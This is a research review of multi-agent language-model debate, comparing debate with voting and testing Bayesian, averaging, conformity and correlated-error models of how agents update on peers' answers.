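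The same pattern holds for more recent models. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on six benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science to software repair, where every agent had the same information. Debate never beat a vote that used the same number of tokens. Four copies of the larger Qwen3.8-27B scored 89.9% on the science questions after two rounds of debate. They used as many tokens as 4.2 independent agents but did not reliably beat one agent working alone.

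Debate beat the vote when He and colleagues divided the decisive facts among the agents. Two rounds of debate among four copies of the 27B model scored 68.8%, although having the agents forward their facts scored 95.9%. The urn model can't represent such cases, because an agent in it adds the same count for a peer's answer whether or not the peer knows something new.

Reading peers' responses hurts accuracy most when agents have few tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, gave each agent a fixed number of tokens for reading and reasoning together, so each peer response it read left fewer tokens for reasoning. They compared debate and voting in 980 combinations of model, task, group size and token limit, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting was significantly better in 57% of them and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the rest. Voting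 led by 42 points at a limit of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point at 6,000. Much of debate's disadvantage in these tests therefore came from cutting short the agents' own reasoning, an effect the urn model does not include.

Some evidence favours debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, with many wins and losses that cancel out. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) measures compute use as computing time per task and reaches the more favourable conclusion in its title. *PACE* puts the average advantage of that paper's multi-agent systems at about two points, based on two comparisons, but gives no separate figure for debate.

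*PACE* also collected 474 comparisons from eight other papers that tested multi-agent systems, including debate, against repeated sampling or a baseline with matched resources. The multi-agent system did no better in 74% of them and was 4.2 points less accurate on average. But most of those papers were written to question such systems, so the 74% figure may overstate how often the systems fail to do better.

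### Does average accuracy stay flat?

Choi and colleagues tested the martingale claim more directly by plotting the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds. With Qwen on HellaSwag, accuracy barely changed, going from 79.0% to 78.7%. But on formal logic it fell with every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. With Llama on arithmetic, it rose from 63.4% to 69.8% from the first round to the second.

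The plots also seem to leave out the largest changes, because they begin at round 1, after the agents have read one another's answers once. Choi and colleagues number the original answers as round 0. A single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time on arithmetic, but the average debating agent was right only 54.0% of the time in round 1. On word problems the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Llama's accuracy fell by about nine points on each of these benchmarks, but rose by four on common-sense questions. The martingale property should hold for the first exchange too.

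Unreadable answers could explain part of these falls. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that peers' reasoning made one model's responses longer. When the experimenters limited responses to 350 tokens, 82.2% of that model's answers to hard multiple-choice questions were unreadable by the third round. Choi and colleagues also set a limit, of 512 tokens. But the problem hardly affected mathematics in *The Cost of Consensus*, and mathematics is where Choi and colleagues' agents lost the most accuracy.

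Even if average accuracy were unchanged, that would not show that beliefs follow a martingale. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. If every group then adopts its majority's answer, accuracy rises to 100% on the first half and falls to 0% on the second. The average stays at 50%, although the direction of change on every question was predictable. Agents that never change their answers would also leave the average unchanged. A proper test has to sort questions by their initial level of agreement and check that accuracy stays the same at each level.

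*PACE* describes another process that can look like a martingale. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The average change in accuracy p is then

(1 − p)a − pb

which is zero only when p = a/(a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, accuracy moves towards 67% from either side, and the remaining distance shrinks by 30% per round. Most of the change comes early, and the later rounds look flat.

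Some experiments fit this pattern better than the urn model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of 23 small models, found that nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Ten teams of mixed models averaged 84.6% in the first round and 87.2% in the second, then stayed level through the fifth. Corrective flips outnumbered harmful ones, which suggests a real upward drift, although the urn model also allows for one in teams of unequal agents. Debate can therefore improve individual agents, but voting did at least as well with the same budget.

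Choi and colleagues ran one test that comes closer to the theorem. On formal logic questions, with a sparse network, they picked three points in the debate for each model, repeated the next round five times from each point, and averaged the results. Average accuracy after the round was always within 2.3 points of what it was before, though it was slightly higher in five of the six cases. This supports the view that a single round leaves expected accuracy roughly unchanged, but the test used only 126 questions.

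### Lasting disagreement

The urn model also predicts how often agents will disagree, which is a sharper test of the model than average accuracy. In the example, a given pair of the five agents has a 0.48 probability of giving different first answers. This probability falls to 0.46 after one round and 0.44 after four, and approaches 0.42 with further rounds. The probability that all five agents agree rises from 9% to only 15% after four rounds.

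Disagreement persists because each agent continues to sample from its belief. If the group's belief settles near 60%, two agents in five will still give the other answer in a typical round, however long they debate. Smaller starting counts make the agents easier to sway, but this effect has a limit. Even if all five agents start with the same 60% belief and almost no counts, the long-run probability that two of them differ is 0.34.

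Real debates often produce much more agreement than this. *The Cost of Consensus* reports 96.5% consensus for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after three rounds on hard mathematics problems. In the *PACE* experiment, five debating agents unanimously settled on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. In the urn example, the chance of a unanimous wrong answer rises only from 1.0% to 2.8% over four rounds. The comparison is rough because the real questions varied in difficulty, but the larger increase in *PACE* is easier to explain if agents follow the majority than if they copy the proportions of the answers they read.

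Agents don't always converge. Qian had recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, debate 50 opinion questions that have no correct answer. The agents ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. They often said they agreed or disagreed with an argument without changing their choice. An urn with small counts would predict more switching. An urn with very large counts would fit, but then the agents would be learning almost nothing from one another.

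### Learning what agents say

The theorem's main limit is that its agents use the Dirichlet update to estimate θ, the probabilities with which agents give each answer. An agent that reads a thousand answers, 600 of them A, becomes almost certain that the group answers A about 60% of the time. It then answers A about 60% of the time itself.

Another Bayesian agent might read the same thousand answers to find out whether A is right. If it believes that the peers are independent and each right 60% of the time, a lead of 200 votes makes it practically certain that A is right. Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they reach different conclusions because the first agent's likelihood conditions each answer on θ, while the second's conditions it on which option is right.

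The difference matters in small groups too. One exchange among five ideal reasoners raised each one's accuracy from 60% to 68%, while an urn agent given the same answers is still right 60% of the time on average. Bayes' rule alone therefore doesn't imply that expected accuracy stays unchanged. That result also depends on the likelihood that Choi and colleagues chose and on the rule that agents sample their answers.

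The proof never uses the fact that the answer it tracks is correct, so the same argument shows that an agent's belief in any wrong answer is also a martingale. An update that treats every answer alike can't favour the correct one. Choi and colleagues accept that an update biased towards correct answers would break the martingale property.

The update is also an imperfect way to learn what agents say, because it treats all the answers as independent draws from a single θ. In fact, each agent draws its own θ, and later answers depend on earlier ones. This double counting makes the agents harder to sway, but it doesn't change their average belief, because the extra answers favour A and B in the expected proportions.

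The urn model could still fairly describe language models that tend to imitate what they read. Copies of one model may also learn little from one another. But a model can read a peer's reasoning as well as its answer, and the urn model gives a bare "A" the same weight as a complete proof of A. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the theory, because real agents also assess what they read. The paper adds a term to the counts for each agent's private critique. If the critique favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does, expected accuracy rises. By the same reasoning, a critique that favours wrong answers lowers it.

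The theorem also needs a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that judges score its quality on a continuous scale, so the proof doesn't apply. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts and counting the groups. When their agents summarised 30 news articles, the best agent's score for word overlap with a reference summary rose from 26.9 to 28.3 between the first and third rounds of debate, and a related score for longer matching sequences rose from 18.1 to 18.5. They interpret these scores as roughly constant, but 30 articles are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

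## The view that language models do not update as Bayesians

The latent-concept formula and the urn model differ on what an agent learns from a peer's answer, but both assume that it learns by Bayes' rule. Critics question this assumption because rules that don't involve evidence may describe debates at least as well, and because a language model may have no coherent belief to update.

### Averaging and stubbornness

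The simplest rival is DeGroot averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. In each round, an agent moves part of the way towards the average belief of the agents it reads:

new belief = old belief + ε × (peers' average belief − old belief)

Here ε is the size of the step, between 0 and 1. If two agents give answer A probabilities of 50% and 80%, and ε is one quarter, they move to 57.5% and 72.5% in the first round and eventually agree on 65%.

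The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards each agent's initial opinion. In each round, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of the DeGroot result, with weight λ, and its initial opinion, with weight 1 − λ. With λ at 0.8, the same two agents move to 56% and 74% in the first round and eventually settle at 60% and 70%, so they never agree.

Under both rules, every later belief is a weighted average of the initial ones, so no belief can fall outside the group's initial range. Neither rule depends on where a belief came from, so an agent moves just as far towards a peer's belief of 80% whether the peer found a proof or copied someone else.

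Averaging and Bayesian updating can overlap, however. On average, the agents in Choi and colleagues' urn model also follow a DeGroot rule.

### Beliefs that leave the initial range

*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* tested both rules on medical diagnosis. Three copies of one model chose among 42 diseases that might explain a set of symptoms. In each of five rounds, every copy reread its own previous answer and one neighbour's, then listed the five diseases it considered most likely, with a probability for each. The experimenters rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and treated them as the copy's beliefs. They ran 30 debates with each of three open-weight models.

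| | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates in which belief in the right disease went over 10 points outside the initial range | 77% | 23% | 27% |
| Average distance outside the range, in points | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Fit of DeGroot averaging to unseen debates | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Fit of the Friedkin–Johnsen model | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Fit of the hidden-anchor model | 0.44 | 0.08 | −0.94 |

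A fit of 1 means the rule predicts every change in belief exactly, and a fit of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average change each time.

In one Llama debate, the copies began with nearly identical beliefs, and belief in the right disease, COVID, rose from 60% to 93%. No averaging rule can produce this. The study's explanation is that each agent has a hidden anchor, a belief that does not appear in its first answer but keeps pulling on its later ones:

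new belief = old belief + α × (neighbour's belief − old belief) + β × (anchor − old belief)

This model is DeGroot averaging if β is zero, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model if the anchor equals the initial opinion. If all three copies start at 60%, the anchor is 95%, and β is 0.34 (the average for Llama), the copies reach 72% after one round and 91% after five.

The anchor model has more adjustable parameters than its rivals, so it will better fit the debates used to estimate them whether or not it is right. The experimenters therefore estimated the parameters from two debates on a case and predicted a third. The anchor model predicted the third debate clearly better than its rivals only for Llama. The pull toward the anchor was about equally strong in all three language models, but Llama's anchors typically lay 33 points outside the initial range, compared with 10 points for the other two.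 The anchor is a fitted number, and the study does not trace it to anything inside the language models.

Small departures from the initial range prove little, because stated probabilities vary by chance. Each debate has three initial beliefs and 15 later ones. If all 18 were random draws from the same distribution, the highest would be one of the later 15 in 83% of debates. When the experimenters counted any departure of more than two points, all three models left the range in about 75% of debates, which chance might explain. Llama's large departures are harder to explain by chance.

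Even a large move outside the range of the agents' initial beliefs shows only that they aren't averaging, because Bayesian beliefs can leave that range too. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely at first, and two agents with independent evidence are each 70% sure of A. Each agent's evidence has a Bayes factor of 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9 and both agents should move to 84%. Averaging would leave them at 70%. The effect is larger with 42 diseases that are equally likely at first. If two agents with independent evidence are each 60% sure of the same disease and spread their remaining 40% evenly over the others, both should move to 99%.

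The copies in the experiment had all read the same symptoms, so their opinions were not independent. Llama's rising confidence could come from counting those symptoms more than once, from an anchor or from further reasoning. A control group of agents that reconsidered alone would help to separate these causes, because an anchor would affect them but peers' opinions could not. Llama's opinions moved more than the other models' did, but its final average opinion favoured the right disease in 43% of debates, compared with 57% for each of the others.

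### A tipping point for conformity

Conformity models describe agents' choices instead of their probabilities. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts one from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Let m be the share of agents choosing the first of two options minus the share choosing the second. In the next round, apart from random variation,

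m(next) = tanh[(λ·z·m + h) / T]

The function tanh keeps m between −1 and 1. The other letters are λ for the strength of conformity, z for the number of peers each agent reads, h for the agents' own leaning towards one option, and T for the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random as it rises. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.)

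The outcome depends on whether λz/T is greater than 1. Suppose the agents have no leaning of their own and start with a 60–40 split. If λz/T is 0.5, the next split is about 55–45, and the group approaches 50–50. If it is 2, the next split is about 69–31, and the group approaches 98–2. The change at 1 is abrupt in a very large group, where physicists call it a phase transition, but gradual in groups of three to ten agents.

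Okawa tested the model on 11 language models with two tasks that had no right answers. In one, agents chose between two symbols, and in the other they assigned jobs to a woman's name or a man's. They saw one another's choices but no reasoning. Okawa could add a bias of known strength by adjusting the probabilities of the output words. At low temperatures, even a weak bias led to near-unanimity, but higher temperatures prevented this. The same thing happened in a more realistic task, where ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios. At low temperatures, they settled within a round or two on portfolios concentrated in American shares.

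In the most demanding test, Okawa estimated each model's conformity and leaning from groups of three copies of that model, then used the estimates to predict how groups of three different models would behave. The predictions were close to the observed behavior. Mixed groups reached a weaker consensus, with m between −0.5 and 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 for the groups of copies.

A low temperature can produce agreement without conformity. A model that picks an option 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 will pick it 88% of the time at 0.1, even if it reads no other model's answer. Growth in the majority from one round to the next is therefore better evidence of conformity than the final level of agreement. Okawa's estimates of conformity for the GPT models on the jobs task were negative, which suggests that any agreement there came from a leaning the models already shared.

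The conformity rule comes from physics, but it also resembles Bayes' rule. Each vote for an option adds a fixed amount, 2λ/T, to the log-odds that an agent will choose it. A Bayesian agent that considers its peers independent and equally reliable also adds a fixed amount per vote. If it samples its answer from its beliefs, it behaves in a single round exactly as an agent following the conformity rule would. A vote from a peer that is right 60% of the time adds log 1.5 to the log-odds, which corresponds to a λ/T of 0.2. A group of such Bayesians therefore passes the tipping point once each agent reads five peers' answers.

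A tipping point thus can't show that agents are not Bayesian. Okawa's tasks are stronger evidence that they are not, because when a question has no right answer, peers' choices can't be evidence about it. But a model told to update its answer may treat the question as though it had a right answer.

### Which probabilities count as beliefs

The effect of temperature is hard to explain in Bayesian terms. If an agent's answer distribution is its belief, then changing the temperature can move that belief from 55% to 88% without any new evidence.

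Experimenters can ask the model for a probability instead, but the probability it states may not match how often it gives that answer. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 70% but answers A 95 times out of 100. If a peer's vote for A has a Bayes factor of 1.5, the vote should raise the stated 70% to 78%, but the observed 95% to 97%. The same response could therefore look like an overreaction by one measure and an underreaction by the other.

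*Hidden Anchors* measures a model's beliefs using the probabilities it states, while Choi and colleagues use sampled answers. Other researchers read the probability of the next word directly, or have a second model judge how confident a text sounds. Findings based on one measure need not hold for another. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same test to the beliefs a model states and the beliefs inferred from its internal state. The test correlates changes in the model's log-odds with the changes that Bayes' rule predicts. The correlation would be perfect even if every change were twice as large as predicted, so the size of the changes needs a separate check.

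Stated probabilities can also be coherent simply because a model's answers are extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the final probabilities GPT-4o and Claude gave resembled those calculated from their own priors and likelihoods, as people's do. But the answers were extreme, and in one experiment 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, which happens when a model assigns the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' rule then leads to certainty from almost any prior, so the match is a poor test of how the models weigh ordinary evidence.

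### When a model reads its own output

A model with coherent beliefs should not, on average, change them by reading its own guesses. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They showed models the results of, for example, 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them continue the sequence. Because the order of the tosses carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction for the 100th toss, averaged over the possible continuations, must equal its prediction for the 51st. If the average shifts, the model is treating tosses it made up as data.

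The researchers compared six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, with a Bayesian statistical model. When the models continued a sequence of coin tosses for 25 more, most stayed within the range of variation expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from it on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. A Bayesian's uncertainty should also shrink at a known rate as data accumulate, but the uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly.

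Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, which contradicts the theory by Xie and colleagues that underlies the latent-concept formula. They recognise that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. They therefore focused on short continuations, which are also more relevant to debates that last a few rounds.

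A later experiment, reported by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *From Drift to Coherence*, is closer to debate. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all their earlier answers in view, and read the exact probability of each option from the model at every step. A coherent Bayesian's average probabilities would not drift, but the models' drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

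The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. An agent debating copies of itself reads similar answers, but with the reasoning included. Llama's accuracy on three benchmarks was 61.2%, 80.7% and 78.0% with the five answers in the prompt, and 61.2%, 80.5% and 78.0% without them. This fits Choi and colleagues' prediction that reading the answers of identical agents leaves accuracy unchanged on average. But a model that ignored the five answers would also show unchanged accuracy, and Kim and colleagues note that passing the martingale test is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

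### Predictable changes of mind

If an agent is Bayesian and its initial beliefs are well calibrated, nobody should be able to predict from its current belief which way that belief will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure how far models depart from this. They fit a straight line to many changes of belief:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

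The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.1 and beliefs of 50% do not change on average, then on average beliefs of 80% will rise by three percentage points and beliefs of 20% will fall by three.

The team of He and Shirado tested six models on forecasts of future events, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step. When models reasoned alone, step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for opinions and 0.09 for papers.

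The team also tested a form of debate in which two copies of a model argue for opposite sides instead of exchanging answers. The score was significantly positive in none of the 18 combinations for forecasts, four of 18 for opinions and 11 of 18 for papers. Twelve of the forecasting scores were slightly negative. Arguing both sides may therefore reduce entrenchment on some subjects, but the debate scores varied too much to establish this.

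Random errors in GPT-4o's scoring can't explain the positive scores. If it rates a starting belief too high by chance, the next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes M below zero. Two other explanations are more plausible. A text may sound more confident as it nears its conclusion, even if the model's answer was settled from the start. Or the model may be underconfident. If its 70% forecasts come true 80% of the time, good reasoning should usually raise them. But such reasoning would also make forecasts more accurate, and He and Shirado's team found that forecasts were less accurate in combinations whose scores were further from zero. Entrenchment is therefore the more likely explanation, at least for forecasting.

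### Order and repetition

Bayes' rule multiplies Bayes factors together, so the order in which evidence arrives should not matter, but for language models it often does. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models read the same balanced set of documents in different orders and stayed closer to their prior belief when the documents supporting it came first. Paraphrases of one document were also often almost as persuasive as separate documents, as we would expect if the models were counting the same evidence more than once.

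*Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a model the same measurements in different orders and found that its predictions could differ. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, made the same predictions each time. Order can also matter in exchanges between agents. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a simulated paediatrician consulted a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a rheumatologist about a patient, and how strongly the paediatrician believed in a diagnosis depended on the order of the consultations.

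Training may not easily remove the effect of evidence order on a model's beliefs. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared a model's belief when a piece of evidence came first with its belief when the same evidence came later. The difference was similar before and after further training that rewarded accurate probabilities.

In the standard debate protocol, the program must paste peers' responses into the prompt in some order. The latent-concept formula and the urn model both predict that this order makes no difference, so an experimenter could test them by shuffling the responses and changing nothing else.

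### Models that can do the calculation

Newer models do much better when they can reason before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first checked whether models' stated probabilities obey the basic laws of probability. Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 50% chance. Someone who bet according to those probabilities would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that together return exactly 1, a guaranteed loss that philosophers call a Dutch book.

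When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, more than half of the 30 scenarios contained a contradiction of this kind for almost every model and law they tested. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Debating agents work in separate conversations, so even copies of one model may lack the common set of beliefs that theories of homogeneous debate assume.

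Filbry and colleagues then tested updating with invented proteins. A model had to use the results of up to six experiments to work out which of eight classes a protein belonged to. The prompt gave the prior probabilities and everything needed to calculate the likelihoods, so the correct probabilities were known exactly. Without reasoning, all five models tested, including three from 2026, soon gave wrong probabilities. By the end, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments did.

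With reasoning switched on, the three newer models came close to the exact probabilities, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools identified the need for a simulation but made up the results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

These results weaken the claim that language models can't update as Bayesians, but they don't show that debating agents do so. The prompt supplies the likelihoods in the protein task, whereas a debating agent has to judge for itself how reliable and independent its peers are.

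The researchers also played Twenty Questions with the models, which had to identify an animal from yes–no answers. They compared each model's beliefs with those implied by its own estimates of how likely each answer was. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The game is more like debate because the model had to supply the likelihoods itself, but an answer about an animal is simpler evidence than another model's argument.

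### Keeping the belief outside the model

Some designers avoid relying on the model to update its own beliefs. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, simulate people discussing a contested proposition. When a simulated speaker softens its position, a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model accepted an argument, drifted out of its role, echoed its opponent or reacted to a change in the prompt. The Belief Engine therefore stores and updates each agent's belief in a separate program.

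One model extracts the arguments from each message, and that model or a separate classifier scores their strength from 0 to 1. The program discards the weaker of two similar arguments on the same side, so that repetition doesn't count twice. It then calculates the log-odds of the proposition as

L = Σ ± log(1 + strength × weight)

with a plus sign for arguments in favour and a minus sign for arguments against. The weight is u, the agent's openness to evidence, for arguments heard in the discussion, and a, its attachment to its starting view, for the arguments it began with. Finally, the program tells the language model what position to express. With u at 0.4, an argument of strength 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.32. Five such arguments would move an undecided agent to 80%.

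In 150 debates, pairs of agents began on opposite sides, and a separate model judged their positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents using the Belief Engine finished 0.53 apart. Agents told to reconsider after each message finished 1.12 apart, or 1.02 if they could also look up arguments. Closer agreement is not necessarily better, and Yang and colleagues chose the rule that produced it. They do not present the engine as a theory of how language models update on their own, or claim that its argument scores are true likelihoods.

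They also applied the rule to 2,495 people whose opinions were recorded before and after online discussions, and the results suggest that Bayesian rules describe people poorly too. The rule's typical error in predicting final opinions was 0.466 on the same scale, only slightly better than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind. Of the participants whose opinions clearly moved with or against the extracted evidence, 542 moved with it and 400 against it.

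Filbry and colleagues think reasoning models may no longer need such tightly controlled updating, because letting the model update for itself worked about as well in their tests. They still recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs, so that those beliefs stay consistent between conversations.

### The reply that models are Bayesian on average

Defenders can reply that Bayesian models of debate describe average behaviour, not the calculation behind each answer. One run may depend on the order of the responses or on random sampling, but these effects could cancel out over many runs. Two studies offer some support for this. Chlon and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Filbry and colleagues cite, found that language models are Bayesian only in expectation, averaged over the possible orders of the evidence. Gupta and colleagues, in a 2025 paper cited in *Martingale Score*, found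 that models shown enough coin flips can follow Bayesian updating despite a biased prior.

The reply works best against order effects. It does not answer the drift that Falck and colleagues found or the positive Martingale Scores, because both are already averages.

Errors that cancel when log-odds are averaged can still lower the average probability of a right answer. Suppose the evidence should leave an agent with odds of 7 to 2 on the right answer, or 78%. Depending on the order of the responses, the agent either multiplies these odds by 7 or divides them by 7. Its log-odds are correct on average, but its probability is 96% half the time and 33% the other half, an average of 65%. Its answers will therefore be less accurate than the Bayesian model predicts. In a debate, its peers then read those answers, so the errors can spread before anyone averages them.

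To support the reply, researchers would have to show that peers' measured reliability and independence predict the average change in agents' beliefs, whether those agents start out confident or unsure. The predictions should also be more accurate than those of averaging, anchor and conformity models with the same number of adjustable parameters.

The rival rules differ most clearly when an experimenter changes the source of an opinion but not the opinion itself. Suppose an agent and its peer both start at even odds and become 70% confident in A, and the agent then reads the peer's answer. Bayes' rule raises the agent's confidence to 84% if it is told that the peer used independent evidence, but leaves it at 70% if it is told that the peer copied the agent's answer. DeGroot averaging predicts 70% in both cases, and a conformity rule predicts the same rise in both.

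## How much new evidence another model's answer carries

How much an agent should update on a peer's answer depends on whether the peer had independent evidence or only copied another agent's answer. Peers in a real debate fall somewhere between these extremes. Before the first exchange, no agent has read another's answer, but copies of one model have the same training, and different models learn from much of the same text. Theories of debate differ on how much this overlap matters. The latent-concept formula treats every response as independent evidence, while Qiao and colleagues assume that copies of one model soon have little new information to give one another.

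### The effective number of votes

The usual measure of overlap is r, the correlation between two agents' errors across many questions. It is 0 if one agent's errors are no guide to the other's, and 1 if both always err on the same questions. If every pair among n agents has the same r, the group counts as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Five agents with an r of 0.5 count as 1.7 votes. However many agents join, the total can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

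*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the vote. If n independent agents are each correct with probability p, the share of correct votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A correlation of r between agents multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the share varies as much as it would in a smaller independent group.

Calculating the group's accuracy requires a fuller model. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, uses a Beta distribution to model how the agents' chance of being right varies between questions. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time overall and r is 0.5. Their majority is then right 61% of the time, compared with 68% for independent agents, and even an unlimited number of agents would reach only 62%. When all five agree, their answer is right 67% of the time, compared with 88% for independent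 agents.

In this model, agents answer any one question independently, as copies of a language model do in the first round. Their errors are still correlated across questions, because some questions mislead all of them. An agent that can't tell whether it faces such a question should discount its peers' agreement, even if no agent copied another.

### How alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random errors would coincide a third of the time. On the second, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and wrong answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random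 errors.

More accurate models made more similar errors. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average accuracy agreed on their errors more often than two average models did, by about 13 percentage points on the first leaderboard and five on the second. Models from the same company also agreed more, but the pattern held after Kim, Garg and colleagues controlled for this. The questions may explain part of the effect, because accurate models fail mainly where a wrong option is unusually plausible or the answer key is mistaken.

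Several studies measure r. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared copies of one model, models from one family and models from different families on reasoning problems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mix of benchmarks and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts of 568 events. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for a group of five models.

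| Study | Agents | r | Votes that five agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| | Models from one family | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| | Models from different families | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Nine models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Chen | 15 models, mixed benchmarks | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| | 15 models, MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models, forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

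For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. With that much correlation, five people count as 2.3 to 3.6 independent votes.

Numerical estimates can overlap even more. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Thirty agents built on one model typically counted as 1.1 to 1.3 independent agents. Averaging their estimates typically reduced the error by only 1% to 2%, because the agents were mostly wrong in the same direction.

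### Choosing peers that err differently

Mixing families helps less than the table might suggest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts false claims at rate p, the rate for both together is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint error rate if errors were independent, and the second is the increase from correlation. With p at 25%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint error rate from 13.0% to 11.1%. Lowering p to 20% with r still at 0.36 reduces it to 9.8%, so a modest gain in accuracy can reduce joint errors more than a large gain in diversity.

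Measurements by Gorbett and colleagues on 15 open-weight models fit this. They used probes, simple classifiers that label a claim true or false based on a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but both probes still labeled the same false claim true 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

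A model's family may be a poor guide to how it errs. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (r = 0.60). Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how models write. They measured how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after allowing for length and character frequency. Models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. Five-model teams chosen for these differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams, but part of that reduction came from teams abstaining when they had no majority.

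Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong 12.5% of the time. But if the third errs exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, every pair is still uncorrelated, and all three are wrong 25% of the time. Chen found a similar gap among 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. The effective number of votes is therefore a useful summary, but it can understate how often a whole group fails.

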